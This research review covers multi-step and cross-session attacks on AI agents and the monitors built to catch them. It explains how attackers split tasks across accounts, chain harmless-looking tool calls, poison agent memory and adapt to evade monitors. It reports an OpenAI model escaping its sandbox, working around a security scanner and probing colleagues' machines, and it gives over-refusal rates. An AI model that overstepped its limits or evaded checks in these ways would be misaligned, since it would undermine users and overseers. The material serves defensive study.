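Linking sessions works only if the provider can tell they belong to the same user. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has one stable identity. They argue that opening new accounts takes effort, may require new payment details and can itself look suspicious. Providers could also adopt identity checks like those banks must carry out.

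A well-funded organisation can do a lot without a stable identity by spreading its requests across many accounts. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's responses to train their own models. This practice, called *distillation*, is legitimate when the model's owner permits it. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

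That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach. The companies bought access through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to AI News, and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. They concentrated on Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as programming and tool use. This resembles the SSH campaigns in which each address made only a few guesses but all the addresses worked through the same list. If the accounts have something in common, a provider can group them by that instead of by name.

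This approach detects distillation more easily than it detects a split attack. Training a model takes millions of similar exchanges, whereas each task in *Hidden in Plain Sight* had at most nine steps. An attacker who sent each step from a different account would leave at most nine seemingly unrelated requests among millions. The provider would need another way to link them, such as a shared payment card or a file that one account created and another used.

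### What monitoring costs honest users

Axelsson's calculation applies to users as well as to log records. Suppose 100 of a service's ten million users are attackers, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It will flag about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than 1% of the users it flags will be attackers.

Some users will trigger more false alarms than others. Someone who asks for recipes is unlikely to trigger one, but a biologist who studies dangerous viruses may send many of the same requests as an attacker. Even the harmless users in Brown and colleagues' test asked about hazardous subjects, so its false alarm figures may be too high for the general public. They are a better guide to what researchers would experience.

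The consequences of flagging a user depend on what the provider does next. Brown and colleagues' defence refuses all further requests from a flagged user, so a false alarm could interrupt months of legitimate research. Having a person review the case first would be fairer, but it takes time, and a campaign like GTG-1002 can do a lot in an hour. Providers could also approve researchers and security testers in advance, but they would have to confirm each person's role with an employer or client, since GTG-1002's operators also told Claude they were security testers.

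Cross-session monitoring also requires the provider to keep records. The requests that look most suspicious may also be the most private, such as questions about drugs, abuse or a criminal charge. If the provider deletes records after a month, an attacker can wait until the earlier requests are gone before sending the next one. Identity checks would make the records more useful for detection but more damaging if stolen. They would also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

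A provider can reduce this intrusion by looking for patterns across many users before examining any one of them. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups excerpts from millions of conversations to reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues point out that Clio's developers published no measurements of how well this works. Grouping is also more likely to find thousands of accounts doing the same thing than one person with an unusual plan.

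An attacker can send some steps to one company and some to another, and run the openly harmful ones on a downloaded model that nobody monitors, so no company sees the whole attack. Companies could combine their records to detect this, but they would be sharing the private requests of millions of people to find a few attackers. Even the combined records would include only the harmless-looking steps.

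## Attacks that unfold over a long agent run, 2025 and 2026

An agent can send emails, delete files and pay invoices itself, while a chatbot's answer does nothing until somebody uses it. An agent can therefore carry out every step of a divided attack. Its actions also take effect immediately, so an alarm at step 40 is too late to stop an email sent at step 30.

Agents often keep files and notes between sessions. A false note that an agent saves on Monday can change what it does on Friday, even if nothing in Friday's conversation mentions it. During a long session, the software that runs the agent may cut or summarise the oldest text to stay within the model's length limit. This can remove information the agent needs, such as an instruction not to contact customers.

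An agent run can contain hundreds or thousands of tool calls, far more than the messages in most chats. This gives an attacker more places to hide one small step of an attack and gives a detector more chances to be wrong. If the detector checks each call separately and wrongly flags one harmless call in 1,000, a harmless run of 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Three origins of a harmful run

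A harmful sequence of actions can start with a malicious user, with hostile content from outside, or with the agent itself.

A malicious user can give an agent harmful instructions, as the operators of GTG-1002 did with Claude Code. In *indirect prompt injection*, the user asks for something harmless, but the agent reads a web page, email or document in which somebody has hidden instructions, and follows them. An agent can also overreach by going beyond its permission while pursuing an ordinary task. For example, an agent that has to free up disk space might delete files that its user still needs.

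Only harm from malicious users or hostile content is an attack in the usual sense, because somebody intends it and can arrange the steps to avoid notice. Overreach has no attacker, but it is common in tests. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 55 tasks with no attacker, whose requests were harmless but ambiguous, urgent or hard to undo. The share of tasks that ended unsafely ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 62% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

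The same monitor has to deal with all three, because in each case it reads the *trajectory*, the record of all the messages, tool calls and tool results from one run. A deleted backup does the same harm whether a criminal, a web page or the agent's own bad judgement led to the deletion, and a monitor that looked only for signs of malice would miss the agent's mistakes.

The origin of the harm does affect what the monitor can rely on. If the user is the attacker, the monitor can't rely on the user's instructions, because they are part of the attack. If the agent has overreached or read something hostile, those instructions are a good guide to what it should have been doing, and the user is the right person to alert.

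### Five attacks on six models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents on 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments, including an online shop and an office with email and a calendar. One model planned each attack, and another carried it out over several *turns*, adjusting to what the agent did. A turn is one message or piece of hostile content from the attacker, followed by the agent's response. The attacker had 5 to 20 turns, depending on the type of attack.

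In two of the five types, the attacker is the user. In *intent hijacking*, the user persuades the agent over a series of messages to do the whole harmful task. In *tool chaining*, the user splits the task into tool calls that each look harmless, which is slicing by meaning.

The other three types use hostile content. *Task injection* adds a harmful task to the one the user gave and links the two with plausible intermediate steps. *Objective drifting* gradually changes the agent's goal. For example, a series of product descriptions might lead a shopping agent to favour a brand even though its user asked for low prices. *Memory poisoning* plants false notes in the agent's long-term memory so that a harmful request later seems acceptable.

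Jiang and colleagues also tried two defences against each type of attack. One changed the agent's prompt, adding a safety reminder for the two attacks by users and repeating the user's request in every round for the other three. The other was a classifier that looked for malicious text in the user's messages or in the content the agent's tools retrieved. The table averages the attacks' success rates over the six models.

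| Attack | No defence | Changed prompt | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56% | 24% | 53% |
| Tool chaining | 91% | 72% | 54% |
| Objective drifting | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 51% | 32% | 38% |

When no defence was in place, tool chaining was the most successful attack against every model. Every task injection against Claude 4.5 failed, but 73% of the tool-chaining attacks succeeded. Jiang and colleagues think its training made it resistant to persuasion, which doesn't help when each tool call looks harmless.

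The paper concludes that defences against one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. That seems too sweeping, because the classifier that checked retrieved content cut the success rate of task injection on Qwen-3 from 93% to 7%. Even a gradual injection has to put its instructions somewhere in the text. Tool chaining supports the conclusion better, since neither defence brought its success rate below 46% on any model. The comparison counts only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how much harmless work the classifiers would have blocked.

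Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more turns. The success rate of task injection reached about 80% against GPT-4o with five turns, and levelled off at about 90% against Qwen-3 after three.

Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection with a one-shot attack that tells the agent to put the harmful task first. Task injection raised the success rate from 51% to 87% on Llama 3.1 and from 2% to 22% on GPT-5.1, but only from 41% to 43% on Gemini 3. Neither attack succeeded against Claude 4.5. Task injection is longer, but it also adapts to the agent's responses and gives the agent a reason to take each step, so length alone may not explain the higher success rates.

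### Planting something in one session and using it in another

Li and colleagues used a more realistic setting than AgentLAB's, in which agents ran real software in isolated containers with local stand-ins for services such as email and banking. In 77 of the tests, a malicious user spread an attack over several sessions. Experts wrote 31 of these tests, and an attacking agent generated the other 46 from harmful tasks that the researchers also tested as direct requests.

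In the early sessions, the attacker plants something, such as a false memory or a malicious *skill* (an add-on package of instructions and code). A later request that looks harmless then triggers it. For example, a user tells an agent on Monday that "the archive" means a certain outside address, and the agent saves this as a note. On Friday the user asks it to send the payroll file to the archive. Friday's request looks routine unless the monitor also checks Monday's note.

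Claude Opus 4.6 judged each trajectory, including a record of changes to files and network connections, and gave it two scores from 0 to 1. The *outcome safety score* measures how far the agent prevented the harm, and a score of 0.5 or less counts as an unsafe outcome. The *security awareness score* measures whether the agent recognised the danger and responded suitably. In the table, an agent counts as having recognised the attack if this score was at least 0.7.

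| Model | Unsafe outcomes, direct requests | Unsafe outcomes, several sessions | Attacks recognised, several sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 25% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 27% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| GLM-5 | 30% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 28% | 49% | 47% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46% | 51% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 39% | 61% | 17% |
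| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37% | 62% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41% | 62% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 44% | 68% | 22% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50% | 74% | 4% |

Eleven of the twelve models had more unsafe outcomes when the attack was spread over several sessions, and the average rate rose from 35% to 51%. The comparison is rough because the 31 attacks written by experts have no counterpart among the direct requests, and both sets are small. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to do better against the multi-session attacks, failing 19 of 77 tests compared with 13 of 46 for direct requests, but that difference could easily be chance.

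Li and colleagues attribute the failures to agents judging each action separately instead of connecting the signs of danger across sessions. The low recognition rates fit this explanation, as does another of their experiments, in which the agent's memory already contained a harmful rule when the test began. On average, 42% of those tests ended unsafely, compared with 9% when the hostile instructions were in new emails, web pages and other outside content. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that agents are much more likely to act on their own notes than on new text, even though an attacker may have written the notes. The weakness isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 failed only 4% of the memory tests.

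It was also the judge, as well as the best-performing model. Li and colleagues chose it after a small trial in which its judgements were the most stable and the closest to people's, but it could still have been biased in its own favour. The software around the model also affects the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59 out of 100 for overall security with one agent program and 44 with another.

Existing defences made little difference. Li and colleagues added three open-source defences to five of the models and averaged the results over five kinds of attack, including the multi-session ones. The largest reduction in unsafe outcomes was from 50% to 40%, for Qwen3.5-397B with a defence called Shield. For MiniMax-M2.5, unsafe outcomes were slightly more common with each of the three defences than with none. Blocking suspicious actions also interfered with legitimate work. In one test with hostile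 outside content, Shield cut GLM-5's unsafe outcomes from 9% to 5%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 96% to 85%.

### Four turns compared with ten

A better way to test the effect of length is to run the same scenario with different turn limits. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 180 scenarios, to supplement a larger test that limited every run to four turns.

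In each scenario, GPT-5.4 plays a user who presses the agent at every turn to exceed its authority. In one, an agent handling building permits looks up the inspection records, which show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. The user mentions a deadline and asks it not to start a full review, and the agent then writes a summary that reports no discrepancy. At the third turn it closes the permit. Closing a permit is a routine action, and a monitor can recognise it as wrong here only by comparing it with the records from two turns earlier. The agent overreaches because a user pushes it, so the case also falls between two of the origins.

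Jia and colleagues divided the scenarios into 16 risk categories. They included extra scenarios from two categories they expected to be sensitive to length: *long-horizon instability*, in which small errors build up over many steps, and *objective drift*, in which the agent's original goal gradually changes.

| Category | Scenarios | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
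| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| The other 14 together | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |

They used McNemar's test, which considers only the scenarios whose result changed, to check whether chance could explain the changes. For long-horizon instability, the test gave a probability of 0.031. With a net change of six, this means that six scenarios became unsafe and none became safe. Chance alone would make all six change in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

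For all 180 scenarios, the probability of 0.035 implies that 17 became unsafe and 6 became safe. Extra turns seldom undo an unsafe action, so those six probably reflect random differences between runs. Without the long-horizon category, the split is 11 to 6, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. So the experiment gives reasonable evidence of an effect in the long-horizon category and little evidence elsewhere.

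Even the effect in that category depends on simulated tools and a model's judgement. GPT-5.4 was the attacker, the judge and one of the five models compared. People who labelled 160 trajectories from the larger test agreed with GPT-5.4's labels 78% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. Many cases are evidently borderline, and because the result comes from six scenarios, a few different labels could change it.

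A model that rarely behaves unsafely can still refuse or stop too often. On a subset of the larger test, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved unsafely in 4% of runs, but in 26% it refused or stopped when it could have continued safely. GLM-5.1 behaved unsafely in 16% of runs and stopped unnecessarily in 9%.

### Longer runs or more attempts?

An agent might fail more often in a long run because length itself weakens it, for example by pushing its instructions out of the text it can consider. Or it might be just as reliable throughout, but the attacker gets more attempts. The operator can limit attempts by ending a session after a few suspicious requests, but if length is the problem, it makes more sense to repeat the instructions or start a fresh session.

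If every turn has the same independent chance of causing a failure, extra attempts alone could explain a larger rise in failures than the one observed. In long-horizon instability, 62.9% of runs failed within four turns, which implies a 22% chance per turn and a 92% failure rate within ten turns. The actual rate was 80%. For the other 14 categories, the same calculation predicts 60%, and the actual rate was 35.5%.

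Extra attempts alone could therefore have produced larger increases than these, so the results don't show that later turns are more dangerous. The increases were probably smaller because some agents fail almost immediately in a given scenario, while others resist however often the attacker tries. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs from their larger test and found that 93 had gone wrong within the first two turns. Some runs also end before they reach the limit, which gives the attacker fewer attempts.

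Length could still be harmful. The runs that are still safe after four turns include most of the cautious agents, and their caution could hide a gradual decline in each one. The attacker applies pressure at every turn, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

AgentLAB comes a little closer to separating them. Jiang and colleagues varied both the number of turns the attacker had and the number of times it could revise its messages. Extra revisions helped less than extra turns, so effort alone doesn't explain the attackers' success. But each extra turn also brought another hostile message. Repeating the user's request in every round reduced objective drifting from 56% to 33%, as one would expect if agents gradually lose track of their instructions. The repetition could also have worked by directly contradicting the hostile text.

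None of these three studies kept the hostile messages the same and varied only the amount of harmless work before them. If the same message succeeded more often after 200 ordinary steps than after two, the difference would be due to the length of the run.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes real cases of overreach by a model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. When employees began using the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

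In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a weakness after about an hour and published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The benchmark's instructions weren't hostile, but the model gave them priority over its user's.

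In another case, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to obtain them from the system that scored the answers. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way around it. It wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to avoid the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was no longer enough. Its existing controls blocked forbidden actions and prompted the user to approve sensitive ones, but steps that each looked acceptable could still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor therefore also has to assess where the whole sequence is heading. The scanner case suggests that an agent that keeps trying can also learn what a particular check misses, as a human attacker would, even without intending harm.

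OpenAI paused internal access to the model while it made changes. It built new tests from the incidents and gave users a better view of what the model was doing in long sessions. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember made them follow those instructions for longer. This is the most direct evidence here that the length of a run itself matters, though OpenAI published no supporting measurements.

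OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Researchers have built other monitors that judge whole runs, including ShadowMem and TRACE.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the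 command timed out, so it was partly luck that it did no harm.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks. It gave no detection or false-alarm rates. It described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and said it was still tuning them to interrupt users less often.

Alerting the user makes sense in these cases because the user wanted the model to stay within its limits. A malicious user who got the same alert could tell the model to carry on.

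## Monitors that judge an agent's whole run, 2025 and 2026

The most direct way to judge a whole run is to reread the full record before each new action, but the amount of reading grows quickly. Over 1,000 steps, the monitor has to read 500,500 steps in total, compared with 1,000 if it read each step once. It also has to find a few suspicious details in a very long text. Researchers have therefore built monitors that carry the evidence forward in a shorter form, such as written notes, a compressed summary or a running score.

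### Notes on suspicious facts

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, which keeps notes on each run, separate from the agent's memory. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, a memory manager adds to the notes anything relevant to safety from the previous step. A judge then reads the notes and the proposed call, but not the full record, and approves or rejects the call. A rejected call never runs, and a human operator receives the reason.

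In one test, an agent found a confidential strategy document, looked up an outside contact and prepared to email him the document. The notes first recorded that the document was confidential, then that the contact worked for a possible competitor. The judge approved the first two steps and rejected the email.

A single small model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both the judge and the memory manager. During training, the judge earns a reward for each correct decision. The memory manager earns a reward for correct decisions at the current step and at later steps, though later ones count for less. This teaches it to record facts that may matter only later.

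Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on tool chaining, the attack that the defences in AgentLAB handled worst. The agent used GPT-5.1, and all the monitors in the table used Qwen3-4B. The last column counts tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| Judge rereads the full record, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
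| Judge rereads the full record, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Notes and judge, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| ShadowMem (notes and judge, both trained) | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version with notes stopped every attack only because it rejected everything. Training made a large difference, but the notes' benefit in stopping attacks is less certain than the saving in tokens because the test was small. The attack success rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests there were 24 attacks. If so, the trained judge without notes let through four and ShadowMem two, a difference that could easily be chance.

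Wang and colleagues also report that ShadowMem kept the success rate at 10% or below for attacks of every length, up to 24 turns. However, the held-out test contained too few attacks to produce those percentages, so they may include attacks from the training data.

A larger experiment used injected instructions in simulated banking and office-messaging tasks. One attack, which spread its instructions over several steps, succeeded 93% to 98% of the time without a defence, depending on the agent's model, and never succeeded against ShadowMem. Of the five other defences, IPIGuard came closest, letting through at most 3.6% of these attacks. But on one model, IPIGuard cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 86.5% to 78.4%, while ShadowMem left that share unchanged. ShadowMem had an advantage because its training data included other runs of the same attacks. It used about 3,000 to 3,500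 extra tokens per attacked task.

The team also let attackers adapt to the monitor. Attackers who knew how ShadowMem worked succeeded in 12.5% of the tool-chaining tests. When they could also read its notes and its reasons for each rejection, and used a powerful coding agent to revise their requests, they succeeded in 25%. In the successful case that the paper describes, the attacker made claims about events outside the run, which ShadowMem could not check. Keeping the notes private would help, and so would giving the monitor an independent source, such as the company's record of who may receive a document.

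### A learned summary beside the full record

ShadowMem selects what to record before it is clear what will matter. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by waiting for the full record. One model, the Compressor, reads the whole run and produces a summary at 16 extra positions after the text. The summary consists of numbers rather than words, and training determines what it captures. A second model, the Reader, uses the summary and the full record to estimate the probability that the run was unsafe. The summary guides the Reader, but any detail it omits is still available in the record.

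Hong and colleagues tested TRACE on three collections of labelled agent runs, using four base models. They compared it with an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same task, a system that looks up safety guidelines, and ShadowMem, which they call by its earlier name, MAGE. The table gives the share of runs that three of these monitors classified correctly with Qwen3-8B as the base model.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | ShadowMem | TRACE |
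|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | 80.2% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | 90.5% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| R-Judge | 92.4% | 92.6% | 93.4% |

The gain was large on one test and about one point on the other two. TRACE had a bigger advantage on LongSafety, where the researchers lengthened the text to more than 8,000 words. Its score on the benchmark's safety measure fell from about 79% to 76%, while ShadowMem's fell from 78% to 55%. This supports the idea that notes written along the way can lose early evidence. But the paper's examples are passages of text, such as medical advice, rather than long sequences of tool calls, and ShadowMem's designers didn't run the comparison.

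Removing the summary cut TRACE's accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop may overstate the summary's value, because the Reader's language model is not trained and relies on the Compressor to adapt it to the task. The fine-tuned model reached 92.4% without a summary.

TRACE has two drawbacks compared with ShadowMem's notes. Both of its models have to read the whole run, and an operator can't read the summary to find out why the alarm sounded. To block actions in time, TRACE would also have to repeat the process before each action. Hong and colleagues leave to future work a version for runs still in progress, so for now TRACE is better suited to reviewing finished runs.

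### A running total of surprise

A monitor can also accumulate evidence without a language model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) describes one that turns each step into 43 to 60 numbers. These cover what the text was about, how uncertain the agent's model was about its words, which tool it called, how long the step took and whether the step failed. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step, and the size of its error measures how surprising that step was.

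The monitor feeds this surprise into a CUSUM, so any excess over the allowance builds up from step to step. It keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm when the largest passes a threshold. A single average could hide a change in one of the three.

This monitor looks for failed tasks rather than attackers. Its targets include agents that repeat themselves, drift from their goal or accept corrupted data. Dubey tested it on 2,823 runs, many with failures he had deliberately introduced. The monitor took less than a millisecond to measure and score a step.

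Comparing the CUSUM with a simpler detector that judged each step alone tests the value of memory. The CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained in the run after a failure, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained.

But the monitor often raised false alarms when conditions changed. When trained on healthy runs of one model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs of another, and its AUC was 0.53, close to chance. Its AUC rose to 0.885 after Dubey recalibrated it for the second model. An operator would therefore need to collect new healthy runs when changing the agent's model, and perhaps when changing its tools or settings.

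The monitor also missed slow changes of goal, as did every similar monitor that Dubey tested, though it caught between 66% and 86% of abrupt ones on four of five datasets. When each step follows predictably from the last, the surprise can stay below the allowance indefinitely. Any CUSUM has this limit, which makes the monitor weak against the failure that most resembles a low-and-slow attack.

In one comparison, simple checks outperformed the CUSUM monitor. They recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results and checked that it had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures and wrongly flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at these failures, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 new runs, again with no false alarms. Such checks work only when a program can calculate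 or look up what should have happened.

A language-model judge caught 55% of the failures Dubey gave it and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted data, whereas the CUSUM monitor caught them all.

### Limiting false alarms over a run of any length

In the previous section's example, a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per tool call had a 63% chance of wrongly flagging a run of 1,000 calls. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequential test to limit the false-alarm rate for the whole run.

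Their method starts with a *verifier*, usually another language model, that scores the run after each step. E-valuator then calculates a running likelihood ratio:

*M*(t) = probability of the scores so far if the run will fail / probability of the same scores if it will succeed

The test raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, α is 0.05 and the threshold is 20. This is Wald's test without a lower threshold, so the monitor keeps checking a run even if it has looked good so far. As with Wald's upper threshold, the chance that a successful run raises an alarm is at most α, however many steps the run takes.

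This limit requires the exact probabilities, which nobody knows. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them from a few hundred labelled runs, and errors in the estimates can push the false alarm rate above the limit. In one test with α at 40%, a variant of the 1/α rule wrongly flagged 41% of successful runs. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found that the 1/α version exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models they tested on mathematics problems.

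E-valuator therefore records the highest ratio in each successful calibration run and chooses a threshold that few of those runs exceeded, with a margin for chance. This restores the limit with a known level of confidence, provided future runs resemble the calibration runs. But with the margins that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful calibration runs, and a limit of one in 1,000 requires about 10,200.

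Sadhuka and colleagues, like Dubey, wanted to detect failed tasks rather than attacks. They tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. On one set, with α at 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. A calibrated threshold on those scores caught 36% and wrongly flagged 12%.

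A limit of 40% is far too loose for most security work, but it can make sense for saving money by abandoning bad runs early. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The statistical part runs on an ordinary laptop, but the verifier requires additional compute.

Schirmer and colleagues questioned whether the ratio was necessary. They put one calibrated threshold on the verifier's latest score and found that this performed about as well as E-valuator and raised alarms earlier. This simpler monitor still has some memory, because the verifier can read everything in the run so far.

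They also tested conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, which is closer to an attack. E-valuator caught more of the successful attempts than the simple threshold did, but no method caught 80%. When the verifier had trained on data similar to another set of harmful responses, the simple threshold did best on that set and caught nearly all of them. The quality of the scores mattered more than how the monitor combined them.

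The false-alarm limit could still hold when attackers are present, because it concerns only harmless runs. The detection rate is less likely to hold, because an attacker can choose steps that score well. If the scores resemble those of a harmless run, the ratio should not rise.

### When an alarm should come

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford measured when monitors raised their first alarm, because a monitor that flags every harmful run can still be useless if it does so after the harm is done.

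They define a *harm window* for each harmful run. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. One run in the benchmark has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. At message 25, the agent commits to sending a phishing email. It collects the passwords people send back, and at message 68 it forwards them to the attacker. A monitor is on time if it first flags the run anywhere from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 1 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

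The window depends on what the agent does rather than what anyone asks it to do, so the same measure covers harm from a malicious user and from instructions hidden in a tool's results. Half the windows for split requests last at least ten messages, while the median for injected instructions is two messages.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 artificial runs:

- 1,165 sets of split requests, about half of them harmful
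- 582 harmful sets mixed with unrelated harmless requests
- 1,644 runs that begin like a harmful run but end with the agent refusing
- 2,828 runs with injected instructions, which the agent follows in about two-thirds of them

Pramod and colleagues took the tasks from earlier benchmarks and had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write the agent's messages and simulate its tools. They tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used a general-purpose model, with different prompts or arrangements, and usually scored suspicion from 1 to 10. The other three used guard models.

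The next table shows results for four of the monitors, with Gemma 4 as the scorer. The researchers limited each monitor to flagging at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: harmful runs flagged | Split requests: first flag in window | Injections: AUC | Injections: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, judging the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 62.4% |
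| Whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 94.9% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 90.0% |

Judging the agent's action barely worsened the results on split requests and greatly improved them on injections. The monitor that judged the tasks together has no entry in the last column because it flagged at least 63% of harmless runs, well over the 10% limit.

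That failure partly reflects the benchmark's definition of harmless. In the harmless injection runs, the agent reads the same malicious instruction as in the harmful ones but refuses to follow it. A monitor that judges the content will find both kinds of run suspicious, and an operator might well want to know about the attempt. But if a monitor stops the agent whenever a malicious email arrives, outsiders can halt the agent's work at will.

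The percentages in the window are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold for each measure on the test data. The share flagged and the share in the window may therefore come from different thresholds. When the researchers set the threshold beforehand on separate runs, Gemma's rate in the window for split requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

### Flags that come too early

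Nearly all the mistimed flags on split requests came before the window, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, one came before the conversation contained anything harmful.

Some flags came one message too early to fall within the window. The whole-conversation monitor that judged the tasks together also scored the user's messages, so it often flagged a harmful request just before the agent agreed to it. After adjusting for this, it did about as well as the version that judged the agent's action. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the rates of five monitors by 14 to 27 points.

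An early flag that stops the run also prevents the harm, so an in-window rate of 16.6% doesn't mean that the other 83.4% of attacks would have succeeded. But an operator who reviews an early flag may find only routine preparation and let the run continue. The benchmark scores an early flag no higher than a late one, although a late flag can't prevent the harm.

### Flags on refused requests

In the refusal runs, the agent follows the same path as in a harmful run until it declines to go further. Pramod and colleagues focused on runs where it refuses at the point when the harm window would have opened. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, far above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless runs.

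The wording of a refusal can confuse a monitor. With nearly every model, the whole-conversation monitor that judged the tasks together gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. It apparently reacted to the harmful plan mentioned in the refusal and missed that the agent was declining to carry it out.

Such a flag is a mistake if the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, since there was nothing to stop. But a refusal is useful evidence if the provider is looking for users who keep making harmful requests. A provider could serve both purposes by recording the request against the user's account without interrupting the agent.

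### What these results leave uncertain

Gemma wrote all the runs and simulated every tool, so the monitors may have learned little about how other agents behave. The researchers repeated the main tests with other monitor models. On split requests, both whole-conversation versions had an AUC of at least 0.90, even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injections, the AUC of the version that judged actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest.

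The start of the harm window is also a matter of judgement. A language model chose it for every set of split requests. A different model labelled 40 of the runs and chose the exact same message in only 67.5% of them. None of the attackers in the main test adapted to the monitor.

### Does more context hide the evidence?

Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better with less information. A monitor that sees more of the conversation can overlook a few suspicious steps among hundreds of ordinary ones, and it also has more harmless steps that it might misread.

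On the Oxford benchmark, however, the monitor that judged actions did better when it was given the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. Its AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.952 on split requests and from 0.921 to 0.985 on injections.

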